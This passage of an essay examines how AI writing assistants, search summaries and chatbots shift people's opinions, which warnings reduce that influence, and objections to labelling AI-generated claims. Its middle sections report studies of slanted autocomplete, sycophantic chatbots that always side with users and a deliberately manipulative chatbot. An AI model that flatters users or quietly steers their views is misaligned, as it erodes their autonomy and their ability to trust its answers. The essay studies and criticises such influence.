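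The evidence for narrowing is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI assistance can make people's ideas and output more alike. The study of podcasts and chatbots provides direct experimental support for narrowing in language, since participants picked up the chatbot's choice of synonym. The evidence is weaker for research topics, because most of the apparent convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard passages from biomedical papers.

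Kim and colleagues' own experiment at ICML offers only indirect evidence. In their survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser policy reported using an LLM, far more than under the ban, yet papers' average scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32. This suggests LLMs didn't make reviewers harsher or kinder, but similar averages don't rule out narrowing. If two reviewers who would have given a paper 2 and 4 both gave it 3 after consulting the same model, their disagreement would disappear without changing the average.

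### Writing with a slanted assistant

Earp and colleagues describe an author who reads a chatbot's paragraph and thinks it is just what she was trying to say. She may be right, or the paragraph may have changed her mind, which experiments show can happen.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports a study by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

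Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on other topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved about half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. They moved even when people rejected the suggested text, and most people noticed neither the slant nor the change in their own views.

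This is the best-replicated result on AI and belief discussed here, but both studies come from Cornell, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants and measured opinions soon after the writing task. The results therefore show that a slanted assistant can influence a writer's opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants influence them or how long the influence lasts.

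Reading AI output can also change people's minds. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) randomly assigned people to search pages about one of four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries shifted attitudes even when they weren't at the top of the page, especially among people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more. People who know little have more reason to defer, so this isn't necessarily irrational. But the experimenters chose each summary's slant, and readers had no way to know that.

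In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. They had little reason to defer to the system, since they knew only that it had been trained for the task.

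### Which warnings work

Warnings might protect readers and writers, but the results so far depend heavily on the kind of warning. In the autocomplete experiments, notices about possible bias or misinformation made no meaningful difference. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that always took their side. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

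Influence through agreement is particularly hard to guard against. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants trusted flattering models more and often called them "objective" or "fair".

Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect participants when an LLM then tried to change their views. The largest measured benefit comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without these notices and by 3.3 points with them. The difference was half a standard deviation and remained after the researchers adjusted for differences among the eight topics.

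The last warning may have worked so well because it was specific and arrived when it was needed. But this is a single experiment, and the chatbot in it really was manipulative. A plain "AI-generated" label is more like the notices that failed, since it gives readers nothing specific to check.

### Objections

Labels may turn readers against true claims, just as lay participants thought less of a researcher who delegated work to a model. Suppose a journal marks 100 claims as AI-generated and 90 of them are true. If the label makes a reader reject one claim in ten at random, she will on average reject nine true claims and one false one. Suppose instead that the journal marks only the 20 claims that nobody compared with their source, and eight of these are false. A reader who looks up those 20 will catch eight of the ten false claims and need not reject any true ones. The risk to true claims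 is a good argument against labels that show only that a claim is AI-generated, but it supports recording which claims were checked and by whom.

A more philosophical objection, that a claim's origin has no bearing on its truth, is nearly right for a machine-checked proof. But when a reader can't check a claim herself, its origin may be some of the best evidence she has. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives readers a reason to ask who funded a study, though it doesn't prove bias, because the companies may simply have picked better drugs to study.

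Human sources are often opaque too. Readers of the 99 physicists' paper couldn't trace most of its numbers, and neither could many of its authors. But Hardwig could ask one of them, William Bugg, how the team had done the work, and physicists elsewhere could look for the same particles with different equipment. Claims from an LLM that retrieves and shows its sources can be easier to trace than claims from a forgetful professor. The greater risk is that thousands of authors will use the same model and repeat the same mistakes, whereas forgetful professors mostly make different ones.

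The hardest objection is that AI can give people access to evidence they could never have used. Hardwig admitted that he couldn't read the mathematics behind relativity. A patient today can have a chatbot explain a trial in her own language, and she may understand it better than she would from a newspaper. AI can also help people think before others influence them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI guide moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before they met their group. Control participants moved 0.24 points before meeting theirs, then changed more than the AI-guided participants during the discussion. The study acknowledges that the early change could be good reflection or steering by the AI.

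Measuring how much people's beliefs change doesn't show whether the change respected their autonomy. Across three experiments in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), AI recommendations strengthened or reversed people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the researchers had slanted them. A participant whose stereotype weakened may have more accurate beliefs, but like the other participants, she didn't choose the slant that produced them.

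Readers can keep these benefits and still have provenance. Suppose a 45-year-old patient who reads only Spanish asks a chatbot whether the heart drug works. If it answers that the drug halves the risk, she has learned something, but she can only accept or reject the answer. If it also shows her a translation of the passage describing the patients, she can see that they were all over 60 and ask her doctor whether the result applies to her.
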